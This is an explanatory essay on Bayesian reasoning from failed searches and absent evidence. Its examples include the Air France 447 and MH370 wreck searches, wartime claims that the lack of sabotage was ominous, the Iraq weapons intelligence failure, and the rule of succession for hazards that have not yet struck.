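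They then drew 75,000 equally weighted points at random from this mixture, each representing a possible position of the wreck. After a failed search, they multiplied the weight of every point by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the weights to sum to 1. This is the same calculation as for the four rooms, but with 75,000 places and no possibility of a hoax, since the wreck certainly existed. They ran it on a modified version of SAROPS, the program that the US Coast Guard uses to plan searches for people and ships lost at sea. SAROPS simulates how thousands of possible positions would drift with wind and current, and takes earlier failed searches into account when it recommends the next one.

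Stone and colleagues updated the map once for each of four failures:

| Failed search | Dates | Detection probability assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships look for floating debris and bodies | 1–6 June 2009 | At most 30% |
| Two ships listen for the beacons on the flight recorders | 10 June–10 July 2009 | 77% within 1,730 metres of a ship's path |
| Sonar scans a rectangle south of the last position | August 2009 | 90% |
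| Sonar scans a larger area, mostly north and west of the last position | April–May 2010 | 90% |

The figure for the surface search is low because the failure surprised the analysts. They had estimated the chance of spotting debris with Coast Guard tables for a four-man raft, which is about the size of the plane's galley, a piece that searchers found on the sixth day. By those tables, the search aircraft should probably have seen something earlier, so the analysts assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. Even a point that the aircraft had covered perfectly therefore kept 70% of its weight. This was cautious, but if they chose so high a figure because of the failure, they treated the failure as weaker evidence than it was. The likelihood should use the chance of an ineffective search as estimated before anyone knew the result.

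The beacon search raises the problem of shared causes. Each of the two flight recorders had a beacon that gives off a sound in water. From earlier crashes, the analysts put the chance that a beacon survives at 80%. They put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 90%, and refused to go higher because makers' and operators' estimates had proved optimistic in past searches. If the two beacons survive or fail independently, the chance of hearing at least one is

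0.99 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.92

where 0.64 is the chance that both survive and 0.32 the chance that exactly one does. If the crash destroys either both or neither, the chance is only 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The recorders might have been close enough together for one impact to destroy both, so the analysts gave the shared case three times the weight of the independent one and arrived at 0.77.

The sonar figures were better supported. The sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums, and Stone and colleagues thought a 90% detection probability was conservative for a field of wreckage. For the 2010 search, oceanographers had used drift calculations to recommend a rectangle, which they described as a 95% confidence zone. If that 95% is taken literally, the rectangle still had a 66% chance of containing the wreck after the sonar failed to find it there (0.095 divided by 0.145). Stone and colleagues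 gave drift a weight of only 0.3, so their map depended much less on the drift calculations.

The beacon search had the worst effect on the map. The ships had covered the plane's expected route, including the place where the wreck lay, so their failure moved probability away from the right area. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 60% probability that the wreck was in the area the ships covered. With a detection probability of 77%, silence lowers that to 26%. If the beacons were dead, the ships could not have heard them anywhere, so the silence was not evidence of where the wreck lay and the figure should have stayed at 60%. If sonar with a 90% detection probability then covers everywhere else and finds nothing, the 26% rises to 78%. Later failed searches of other areas can correct the effect of a misleading search, but only if the map still gives some probability to the area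 that search covered.

Because Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons, they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. The BEA resumed the search in 2011, starting near the middle of the circle, and after one week, on 3 April, found the wreck about 14,000 feet down. It lay in a high-probability area of the second map. One recovered beacon made no sound when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery.

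The analysts later regretted averaging in the drift of the bodies as a rival scenario. They thought they should have treated it as evidence and multiplied the other two scenarios by it. They also thought they should have calculated the probabilities of the wreck's position and the beacons' failure together. By their figures, there was a 16% chance before the search that the crash had destroyed both beacons. If the wreck was in the area the ships had covered, silence raised that chance to 70% (0.16 divided by 0.23).

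For a point that one ship passed once, a joint calculation gives the same result as the original method, since the 77% already allows for dead beacons. The results differ for points that the ships passed more than once. The paper describes multiplying a point's weight by 0.23 for each path that came within range, so two passes would cut it to about 5% of its original value. But if the crash had destroyed the beacons, both passes would fail for the same reason. Allowing for this leaves the point with about 17% of its original weight, about three times as much as the paper's method would.

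Stone and colleagues conclude that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. That is plausible, but one success is limited evidence for a method. They also set the beacon search aside to draw the map they call remarkably accurate, so their doubts about the beacons mattered as much as the formula. The formula made those doubts easy to act on, because every assumption was a number they could change.

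### Malaysia Airlines flight 370

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. It turned off its route and flew on for hours, exchanging only brief automatic signals with a satellite. From the last of these signals, investigators worked out that the plane was somewhere on the "seventh arc", a curve in the southern Indian Ocean whose points are all the same distance from the satellite.

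The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search, which ran sonar over more than 120,000 square kilometres of sea floor between October 2014 and January 2017. That is about seven times the area of the Air France circle. The search found four shipwrecks but not the plane.

The ATSB did more than the Air France searchers to measure how often it would miss. According to its report *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), every sonar system had to find targets on a test range before a ship could start work, and several teams checked the data, including an independent expert in the United States. The agency rated its confidence of detecting the wreckage at more than 95% where the sonar data were good, about 70% where rough or complex sea floor could hide debris, and zero where data were missing. Ships searched 48% of the difficult areas at least twice. Two independent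 searches at 70% would find the wreckage 91% of the time, but a second pass is worth less if the same rocks hide the debris from it. Extra analysts can catch what a colleague overlooked, but not debris that the sonar never recorded. In one steep, high-priority area the ships therefore varied their routes and also sent down an underwater robot.

The failed search for MH370 changed the investigators' view of how the plane had flown. According to the ATSB's *MH370* (2016), analysts considered five ways the autopilot might have steered the plane south, and at first treated them as equally probable. The satellite data favoured two of them, which generally led to the southern part of the search area. When sonar found nothing there, the other three, which ended further north, became more probable.

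For one version of the map, the analysts removed the searched areas, as if sonar could not miss. Late in 2015 they had calculated that the plane was ten times as likely to have crossed the arc near 38°S as near 36°S. If sonar finds 95% of wrecks, a searched spot near 38°S keeps a twentieth of its probability, so it is still half as likely to hold the wreck as an unsearched spot near 36°S. On those figures alone, removing it would be a considerable simplification. A higher detection probability would reduce the error, and later studies of drifting debris made the far south less likely.

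At the end of 2016, experts reviewing the evidence for the ATSB recommended searching another 25,000 square kilometres, roughly between 33°S and 36°S. They said this would cover all the remaining places where their analysis suggested looking. In 2018, according to the ATSB's *MH370 search overview*, the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched immediately north of the first area. It covered more than 112,000 square kilometres and found nothing.

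Malaysia then agreed to a new search of 15,000 square kilometres, for which Ocean Infinity will receive $70 million if it finds the wreckage and nothing if it doesn't. The company searched briefly in March 2025 and again from the end of that year. It stopped in January 2026 without finding the wreckage, according to AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026). Gartland (2026), in *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6*, puts the company's total since 2018 at more than 140,000 square kilometres. Adding the ATSB's search brings the total to over 260,000 square kilometres, although the ships covered some places twice.

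In June 2026 Malaysia extended the contract to the end of June 2027. ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026) reports that about half of the new area, 7,429 square kilometres, was still unsearched. The search resumed on 6 December and will take 60 days, with interruptions, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026). The Malaysian transport ministry describes the area as the one most likely to contain the plane. That only ranks it above other places, and after so many failed searches even the highest remaining probability could be low.

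### What the failures show about the assumptions

The searches for flight 370 assumed that the satellite data were sound, that the plane flew roughly as modelled, and that it came down close to the arc. Each failed search makes it more likely that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find the plane if they were all right.

By the end of 2016, the ATSB had covered more than 85% of the most probable flight paths, with a detection probability above 95%. Suppose there was a 5% chance before the search that the assumptions were wrong and the plane was somewhere else, and an 85% chance that it was in the searched area if they were right. The overall chance that it was in the searched area was then 85% of 95%, or 80.8%. Suppose also that sonar finds 95% of the wrecks in the area it covers, and that a second search, with the same detection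 probability, covers 85% of the area the models left to search.

| Where the plane is | Before the search | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search area | 80.8% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| In the rest of the area the models allow | 14.3% | 61.2% | 23.3% |
| Somewhere else, because the assumptions are wrong | 5% | 21.5% | 42.4% |

The 5% and the size of the second search are invented, but the calculation shows how doubt about the assumptions grows. If the assumptions were right, the first search still had a 19% chance of failing, so its failure was not very surprising. That failure multiplied the odds that the assumptions were wrong by about five, and the two failures together multiplied them by 14. Both failures would raise an initial doubt of 1% to 12%, and an initial doubt of 20% to 78%. After two failures, the first search may also have passed over the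 wreck, and that possibility becomes a serious one.

We cannot tell from the failed searches which assumption is wrong. The searchers were certain to find nothing if the satellite data were misleading or if the plane glided far from the arc. Both hypotheses have a likelihood of 1, so the odds between them are the same as before the search. Investigators need other evidence to choose between them. The ATSB argues that the final satellite signals fit an unstable, rapid descent, and that a recovered wing flap had probably not been extended for a landing. Both count against a long controlled glide, which the agency calculated could have carried the plane more than 100 nautical miles.

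More than 20 pieces of debris have washed up on islands in the western Indian Ocean and on the African coast. They are very strong evidence that the plane crashed in the Indian Ocean, but they give only a rough location within it. For the ATSB's review, oceanographers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that the drift best fitted a crash near 35°S. In 2019, *Markov-chain-inspired search for MH370* used drift data to make a Bayesian estimate near 31°S, with a 95% interval about 12 degrees long, assuming that each piece of debris had drifted independently.

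Some of the disagreement is about another failed search. The CSIRO analysis counted strongly against a crash between 25°S and 32°S, partly because aircraft and ships searching the surface in March and April 2014 had seen no wreckage. The strength of that argument depends on how likely they were to see wreckage if it was there. After flight 447 crashed, searchers took almost six days to find the first debris, and Stone and colleagues thought it more likely than not that the search had been ineffective for most of that time. If the surface search for flight 370 was similarly unreliable, its failure is weaker evidence against the northern sites. CSIRO also had other evidence against those sites, including that no debris was found in Africa before December 2015.

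Gartland describes some investigators who doubt that the satellite data are valid and others who accept the data but dispute what people have inferred from them. The oceanographer Charitha Pattiaratchi and the amateur investigator Blaine Gibson favour an area between about 28°S and 33°S and want searchers to look further from the arc. In 2018 Ocean Infinity searched only a narrow strip of that area, along the arc. Its failure to find the wreck is therefore evidence against a crash in that strip, but not against a crash elsewhere in the area.

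The same arithmetic applies to the search that resumed in December 2026. If the unsearched part of the site has, say, a 10% chance of containing the wreck and sonar would find a wreck there 95% of the time, another failed search would cut that chance to about 0.6%. The chance that the wreck is in any other place, including those already searched, would rise by about a tenth of its current value.

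## Threats that hide, and silence read as a warning

Unlike a missing letter, people planning an attack can try to avoid being found, and those watching for them may suspect that a quiet spell is part of the plan. Can finding nothing ever make the threat itself more probable?

Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, treated an absence of sabotage as a warning when he was California's attorney general. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor, he told a congressional committee in San Francisco why he supported removing people of Japanese descent from sensitive areas. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, he complained that many people took the lack of sabotage since the war began as a sign that nobody had planned any. He called that lack "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He was convinced that the saboteurs were waiting for a set date, because scattered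 incidents would have put the authorities on alert.

General John DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast, had made the same argument a week earlier. In his recommendation to remove the Japanese population, he called the lack of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". On 19 February President Roosevelt signed the order that permitted the removal, and over the following months the army forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

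Yudkowsky criticises Warren in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, drawing on an account by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. (Dawes calls Warren the governor and has a questioner bring up the lack of sabotage, but in the transcript Warren is attorney general and brings it up himself.) A fifth column, a hidden group that helps the enemy from inside the country, might well delay its sabotage. But Yudkowsky argues that sabotage is even less likely if there is no fifth column, so the lack of it should have made Warren less worried.

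### When silence raises the probability of a threat

Silence raises the probability of a threat only if silence is more probable with the threat than without it. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, this means the likelihood ratio must be above 1. Suppose you give a plot a prior probability of 50% and compare two sets of assumptions about how probable silence is with and without the plot.

| Chance of quiet if there is a plot | Chance of quiet if there is none | Probability of a plot after quiet | Probability of a plot after an incident |
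|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 42% | 86% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

In the first row, the products for quiet are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for a plot and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for no plot. Dividing 0.35 by their total gives a 42% probability of a plot. In the second row the products are 0.45 and 0.3, so quiet raises the probability of a plot to 60%.

Anyone who adopts the second row must also accept its last column. If plotters are so disciplined that quiet is evidence of a plot, then an incident suggests that somebody else is responsible and must lower the probability of a plot to 20%. Otherwise the two posteriors could not average out to the prior. Treating both quiet and an incident as confirmation is incoherent, like the reasoning of the witch-trial courts that Spee attacked.

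Justice Frank Murphy saw this problem in DeWitt's argument. Dissenting in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the removal, he wrote that the military leaders had apparently left Japanese Americans no way to escape suspicion. There is no record of what Warren would have concluded from an act of sabotage, but it is hard to believe it would have reassured him.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that quiet and sabotage can both be evidence of a fifth column, because a fifth column might produce either. But an observation can be compatible with a hypothesis without supporting it. A quiet month supports the hypothesis of a fifth column only if quiet is more likely with one than without one.

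### Could Warren have been right?

Yudkowsky treats it as obvious that quiet is more probable without a fifth column. Usually it is, but another reader's comment shows how it could fail. Warren may have had three hypotheses in mind: that nobody would attempt sabotage, that individuals would attempt it without any coordination, and that an organised group was waiting. If he thought the first very improbable, the quiet would favour the third over the second. With invented figures, the second row of the table could come about like this:

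| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of quiet | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends sabotage | 10% | 1 | 10% | 13.3% |
| Individuals act on their own | 40% | 0.5 | 20% | 26.7% |
| An organised group is waiting | 50% | 0.9 | 45% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | | 75% | 100% |

So Warren's argument can be coherent, but it depends on a very suspicious prior. The table assumes an 80% chance of individual saboteurs if there was no organised group. With the same likelihoods, quiet raises the probability of an organised group only if that chance is above 20%, and lowers it below that. Even in the table, quiet reduces the probability that anyone intends sabotage from 90% to 86.7%.

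The people best placed to judge did not share that suspicion. According to the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter from a federal commission's history of the removal, K. D. Ringle of naval intelligence estimated that about 3,500 people of Japanese descent nationwide might act as saboteurs or spies, and that the authorities could identify them individually. The FBI had arrested its main suspects in December, and by mid-February the Justice Department held 2,192 Japanese. Some of the quiet might therefore have been because saboteurs were already in custody, and that would have been a reason to remove fewer people. Murphy similarly called the lack of convictions some evidence both of loyalty and of the success of existing methods.

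Warren's theory could also be tested against Pearl Harbor, because he expected the sabotage to accompany a Japanese attack. The FBI's agent in charge in Hawaii testified that there was no sabotage during the raid. An organised group waiting for an attack should have acted then, so the absence of sabotage that day was much stronger evidence against such a group than the absence of sabotage in California. Warren probably didn't know that there had been no sabotage in Hawaii. Navy Secretary Frank Knox had wrongly told reporters in December that Hawaii had seen some of the most effective fifth-column work of the war. Nobody at the top of the government promptly corrected him, and Warren cited "what happened at Pearl Harbor" as a reason for suspicion.

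Warren read a second silence in the same way. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty, and all said no. He found this almost unbelievable, because Germans and Italians often came forward. But he also told the committee that local officers had instructions to leave subversion to the FBI and pass on whatever they heard. According to Ringle, many American-born community leaders had been giving such information to federal agencies. The district attorneys and sheriffs would probably have heard little however loyal the community was, so their answers were poor evidence about its loyalty.

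### A threat that only hides well

When a detector can give false alarms, silence raises the probability of a threat only if the detection probability is lower than the false-alarm probability, so hiding well is not enough to make silence a warning.

In the example of the bomb in one of four rooms, suppose the bomber has disguised it so well that a search finds it only 5% of the time. If officers search all four rooms and find nothing, the chance of a bomb in the building falls from 60% to 58.8%. With a perfect disguise, it stays at 60%. Better hiding brings the probability after a failed search closer to the prior but can't push it above the prior, because a search that never gives false alarms is certain to find nothing when there is no bomb. So the thought that "they must be hiding it well" is a good reason to give a failed search little weight, but it never justifies being more worried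 after the search than before.

Silence is a warning only if the threat suppresses signs that would otherwise be there. Large cargo ships, for example, normally broadcast their position. A ship that stops broadcasting in mid-ocean is more likely to be smuggling than one that continues, because honest captains seldom switch the transmitter off. A smuggler would hide better by leaving the transmitter on. Warren's argument likewise required that some sabotage would normally occur without a plot, and that the plotters had reduced it.

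### When the hider knows the search plan

A person who hides a bomb can also choose the place knowing where the searchers will look. This reverses the role of the informed host, who knows where the object is and chooses which door to open. The prior for each place then depends on what the searchers are expected to do.

Mathematicians study such problems as *search games*. Suppose that there is a bomb in one of two rooms and that the officers have time to search only one. In the bare office, a search finds a bomb 90% of the time. In the cluttered storeroom, it does so 45% of the time. The bomber wants to avoid discovery and doesn't care which room the bomb is in. The chance that the officers find it is:

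| | Bomb in the office | Bomb in the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Officers search the office | 90% | 0 |
| Officers search the storeroom | 0 | 45% |

If the officers think the rooms are equally likely, they will search the office, because a search there works twice as well. But if they always do that and the bomber knows it, the bomber will put the bomb in the storeroom and they will never find it. Always searching the storeroom fails in the same way. The officers have to be unpredictable, and they must decide how often to search each room.

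Let *x* be the chance that they search the office. They find a bomb in the office with probability 0.9*x*, and one in the storeroom with probability 0.45(1 − *x*). A bomber who knows *x* will choose the room where the bomb is less likely to be found, so the officers do best by making the two probabilities equal. They are equal when *x* is 1/3, which gives the officers a 30% chance of finding the bomb in either room. If they tossed a coin to choose the room, the bomber would use the storeroom and they would find the bomb only 22.5% of the time.

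The bomber can likewise keep the officers' chance of success at 30%, whichever room they search, by using the office a third of the time and the storeroom two-thirds of the time. Neither side can do better against a careful opponent, so this is the solution of the game. In general, for detection probabilities *d*₁ and *d*₂, each side should choose room 1 with probability *d*₂ ÷ (*d*₁ + *d*₂), and the officers succeed with probability *d*₁*d*₂ ÷ (*d*₁ + *d*₂).

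The officers should therefore make two out of three searches in the room they search less well, because the bomber would rather hide there. If a bomb in the office would kill more people, the bomber might accept a higher risk of discovery there, and the officers should search the office more often.

Predictability also changes how much a failed search tells you. Suppose the call has a 50% chance of being a hoax, and the officers search the office and find nothing.

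- If they think the bomber chose a room at random, they will lower the chance of a bomb to 35%.
- If the bomber knew that they always search the office, the bomb could only have been in the storeroom. The search was certain to fail, and the chance is still 50%.
- If they chose the room at random with the odds above, and the bomber did too, the chance falls to 41%.

A bomber who knows the officers' search routine can put the bomb where they won't look, and finding nothing can then falsely reassure them. The mistake is to treat the probability of detecting a bomb in the office as the probability of detecting one wherever the bomber might put it.

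A bomber might also move the bomb during the search. If someone carries it from room 4 to room 1 after officers have cleared room 1, the officers may find all four rooms empty while the bomb is still in the building. They can keep treating a searched room as ruled out if they lock or guard it.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. A presidential commission that investigated this estimate wrote in a 2005 chapter, *Case Study*, that the assessments "were all wrong". After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators who could search the country freely found no sign of a nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical stockpiles.

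United Nations inspectors began looking for such weapons in 1991. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, used the slogan about absence of evidence at NATO's headquarters in June 2002, and Stephens presents this as a comment on the inspectors' failure to find anything. But the inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and nobody was searching there in June 2002, so the lack of recent finds was weak evidence about anything Iraq might have built since they left. The slogan fitted much less well after the inspectors returned in November 2002. They visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles, and each visit that might have revealed one but didn't should have lowered the probability that any existed. Stephens allows that Rumsfeld might only have meant that missing evidence can't logically prove the weapons didn't exist, which is true.

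The analysts had good reason to distrust silence. In November 1990 the agencies had detected no coordinated nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and estimated that Iraq probably wouldn't have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. Iraq kept trying to deceive inspectors in the following years. It had used chemical weapons before, and it had not accounted for all the stockpiles it had declared. Other countries' intelligence services also believed it had weapons. Defenders of the agencies asked how anyone could have concluded from all this that Saddam Hussein had none.

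The commission accepted part of this defence. It thought the analysts' hypothesis was reasonable and did not blame them for missing what only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew. But it criticised them for letting the hypothesis become a presumption. They began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons, and some treated contradictory information as a further sign that Iraq was hiding something.

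Analysts' experience in 1990 justified lowering the detection probability, but not treating a failed search as evidence that Iraq had weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons and expected inspectors to find them 80% of the time. A failed inspection would lower the analyst's confidence to 64%. If Iraq's skill at concealment cut the detection probability to 20%, the same failure would lower that confidence only to 88%. An analyst who remembered 1990 could therefore stay almost as confident after one failed inspection, but not become more confident.

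The aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy show the difference. Most of the agencies thought that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said that they were for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have given that explanation whether it was true or not, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and analysts could reasonably ignore it. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. Analysts should not have set that match aside, because it was much more likely if the tubes were for rockets. The commission concluded that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

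The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar finding the year before. According to Arms Control Today, both inquiries blamed a presumption that Iraq was concealing weapons, which led analysts to dismiss evidence that it had none. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had reviewed the CIA's failure to see that the Shah of Iran might fall for the agency, found some of the same errors in the Iraq analysis. He thought the analysts had ignored negative evidence and had not tested other hypotheses. He criticised the inquiries for the same faults and for not comparing Iraq with other cases. The comparison matters because a presumption of concealment sometimes leads to the right answer, as it would have in 1990.

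There is a separate dispute about whether anyone pushed the analysts towards their conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) raised the possibility of political influence, citing how far the October 2002 estimate had shifted from earlier ones. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments.

Another possible defence of the analysts is that a reasonable estimate can turn out to be wrong. Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, argues that the failure to find weapons doesn't show that the earlier estimate was a mistake, because evidence could only ever have made the weapons probable. This is right as a general point, since claims made with 90% confidence should be false one time in ten. But the commission mainly criticised how the analysts handled their evidence and how little they told policymakers about its weakness, and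 that criticism would stand even if soldiers had found a stockpile. Wolf also suggests that there could be other reasons why nobody found the weapons. That was a fair caution in the first weeks after the invasion, but it became much weaker after a long search that nobody in power obstructed.

### When an argument from ignorance is a good one

The demand that Iraq prove it had no weapons resembles what philosophers since John Locke have called the *argument from ignorance*, which textbooks usually list as a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) begin *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* with a terrible example, "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", and one that can be a good argument, "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". They argue that the difference lies in the probabilities and that nothing is wrong with the form itself.

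The strength of the drug argument depends on the tests. Suppose a trial detects a toxic drug 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time, and that you start with a 50% probability that the drug is toxic. If the trial finds a toxic effect, the drug is 94% likely to be toxic. If it finds none, the drug is 83% likely to be safe, so the negative argument is a little weaker but still strong. Hahn and colleagues show that, from an even prior, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever the test is better than chance and better at clearing safe drugs than at catching toxic ones. They think many clinical and psychological tests are like this.

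To see whether people judge arguments in this way, they asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues on topics such as cloning and the privatisation of public transport, and to rate from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Positive arguments scored 4.53 on average and negative ones 4.27, a small difference. The source mattered much more. Arguments from reliable sources scored 5.58 and those from unreliable ones 3.21. People were evidently willing to accept a negative argument, and they considered whether the person making it was likely to know.

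The ghost argument goes from a lack of evidence *against* something to the conclusion that it exists. This too can be reasonable. Suppose you ask whether Smith is coming to the office picnic, and the organiser says he hasn't declined. That means he is coming if everybody has replied, but it is worthless if nobody has. The inference depends on how complete the record is, which Hahn and colleagues call its *epistemic closure*. A railway timetable is nearly complete, so if it doesn't list a stop, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there.

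In a second experiment, 72 students judged arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive, which was searched for evidence that two countries had signed a secret treaty. Arguments of the ghost type scored 3.36 on average, low but well above zero. In the library case, the ghost-type argument scored 6.16, higher than the 4.0 for the ordinary negative argument. People apparently found it more natural to assume that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as missing than to conclude that it is missing because the catalogue doesn't list it as there.

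The same test applies to Iraq's unaccounted stockpiles. A government that had kept its weapons would almost certainly be unable to show that it had destroyed them. How much that inability tells us depends on how often a government that had destroyed its weapons would also be unable to show it. Suppose the records would have gaps 95% of the time if Iraq still had weapons and 60% of the time if it didn't. From a prior of 50%, the gaps would raise the probability of weapons to 61%, so they would be evidence of a threat. But the regime was so secretive that few people within it knew that some of the stocks were gone. If that secrecy meant a disarmed Iraq would have left gaps 90% of the time, the probability would rise only to 51%.

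With the first set of figures, complete records would have lowered the probability to 11%. Analysts could count gaps in the records against Iraq only if they were also willing to count complete records in its favour, but some were already treating any evidence that contradicted their view as deception.

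## Hazards that have not struck yet

Some hazards can be detected only when they do harm. Nobody can open a door, as in the Monty Hall problem, to check for next year's asteroid or an unknown side effect of a new drug. People learn about such hazards by living through another year or treating another patient. Each year or patient without harm is a non-detection, and a run of them often convinces people that the danger was imaginary.

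How reassuring three safe trials should be depends on how the hazard works. The fourth trial may be slightly safer than the first or considerably more dangerous.

### A small risk at every step, or none

Some commentators argued that people who feared escalation over Western arms deliveries to Ukraine had been wrong, because Russia had not started a world war over rocket launchers, longer-range missiles or F-16 fighters. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds by comparing two hypotheses that start at even odds, one in which each new type of weapon brings a 2% chance that Putin uses a tactical nuclear weapon and one in which it brings no such chance.

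A safe delivery has a probability of 0.98 under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one, so each safe delivery multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.98. After three, the odds are 0.94 to 1, and the probability of the risky hypothesis has fallen from 50% to 48.5%. It takes 114 safe deliveries to bring the odds to ten to one against the risky hypothesis. For any small risk *r* per step, the number needed is about 2.3/*r*.

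Three safe deliveries also hardly change the future risk. The chance of at least one nuclear strike in the next 50 deliveries was 31.8% before the first delivery and is 30.8% after the third. A single strike, however, would refute the no-risk hypothesis.

### A threshold on a rising scale

In Alexander's main example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and 500 mg, and both turn out to be safe. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

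Here the hazard begins at one point on the scale, and each safe dose rules out every threshold up to that dose. Suppose there are five doses, with a 50% chance that the harmful threshold lies among them, split equally. As with the desk drawers, each safe dose lowers the probability that the threshold is among the five doses, but raises the probability that it is at the next one.

| Safe doses so far | Chance that the threshold is among the remaining doses | Risk of the next dose |
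|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The patient is right that the drug now looks less likely to be harmful within this range, but the next dose is still the riskiest so far, as the doctor says.

Larger steps make the effect stronger. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2,000 mg, Alexander's four doses carry risks of 5%, 7.9%, 14.3% and 33.3%. There was a 75% chance that the first three would all be safe, so the three "wrong" warnings are no evidence that the doctor was a fraud.

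The two models also call for different kinds of caution. If there is a threshold, a patient who has tolerated 500 mg can safely take 500 mg again, provided that the drug doesn't build up in the body and the threshold doesn't move. The danger is in taking a higher dose. If the risk is the same at every step, repeating a step is as dangerous as taking it the first time, and only stopping removes the risk. Alexander's Ukraine example uses a fixed 2% risk, but he also says that some level of escalation would obviously start a war, which implies a threshold. If there is a threshold, each safe delivery of a more powerful weapon makes the next one more dangerous.

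A reassuring check can go out of date because some hazards develop later. Alexander says he dismissed claims in 2024 that President Biden had dementia because he thought earlier claims, in 2020 and 2022, had been wrong. He estimates that an old man has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so there was about an 8% chance that Biden had developed it in the two years after the last reassuring sign.

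An Astral Codex Ten reader asked when someone who thinks an event is inevitable should conclude that it isn't coming, and another reader answered with an example. If you are 99% sure that something will happen in the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely, you should still be 98% sure after 500 days without it. After 990 days, the probability is down to about 50%, because the chance you originally gave to the last ten days is almost equal to the 1% chance you gave to it not happening within the 1,000 days.

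The same calculation applies to Fidel Castro, whose death people predicted for decades. Alexander says that even reaching 110 would barely have raised the probability that Castro was immortal, since ordinary mortality tables allow a small chance of living that long and the prior probability of immortality is minute. Reaching 150 would have raised it much more. So a warning that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does become slightly less credible when nothing happens, although Alexander writes that it "doesn't count as a failed prediction".

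### An unknown rate

Often nobody can put a figure on the risk per trial. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this in the eighteenth century by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable at the start. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and averaging this over all rates gives 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + 1 safe trials is likewise 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing 1/(*n* + 2) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next trial is safe, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so

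chance of harm on the next trial = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

The *rule of succession* estimates the risk from a hazard that has never struck. The risk on the next trial is 1/5 after three safe trials and 1/102 after 100. But after 100 safe trials, the chance that the next 100 are all safe is only 101/201, or about 50%.

| Model | Risk of the first trial | Risk of the fourth, after three safe trials |
|---|---|---|
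| 2% per trial or no risk, at even odds | 1% | 0.97% |
| Threshold with a 50% chance of being among five doses | 10% | 14.3% |
| Unknown rate, every rate equally probable | 50% | 20% |

The rule assumes that the rate is the same in every trial and that one trial doesn't affect another. It also assumes that we know almost nothing about the hazard beforehand, and it starts with a 50% chance of harm, which is far too high for most hazards. Laplace used it to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would give far higher odds.

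Someone using the rule can represent existing knowledge as imaginary trials. A pharmacologist who thinks a side effect affects about one patient in 1,000 can reason as if 998 patients had already taken the drug safely. Another 100 safe patients then lower the estimate only to one in 1,100. Laplace's starting point gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so no number of safe trials can convince someone who uses it that there is no hazard.

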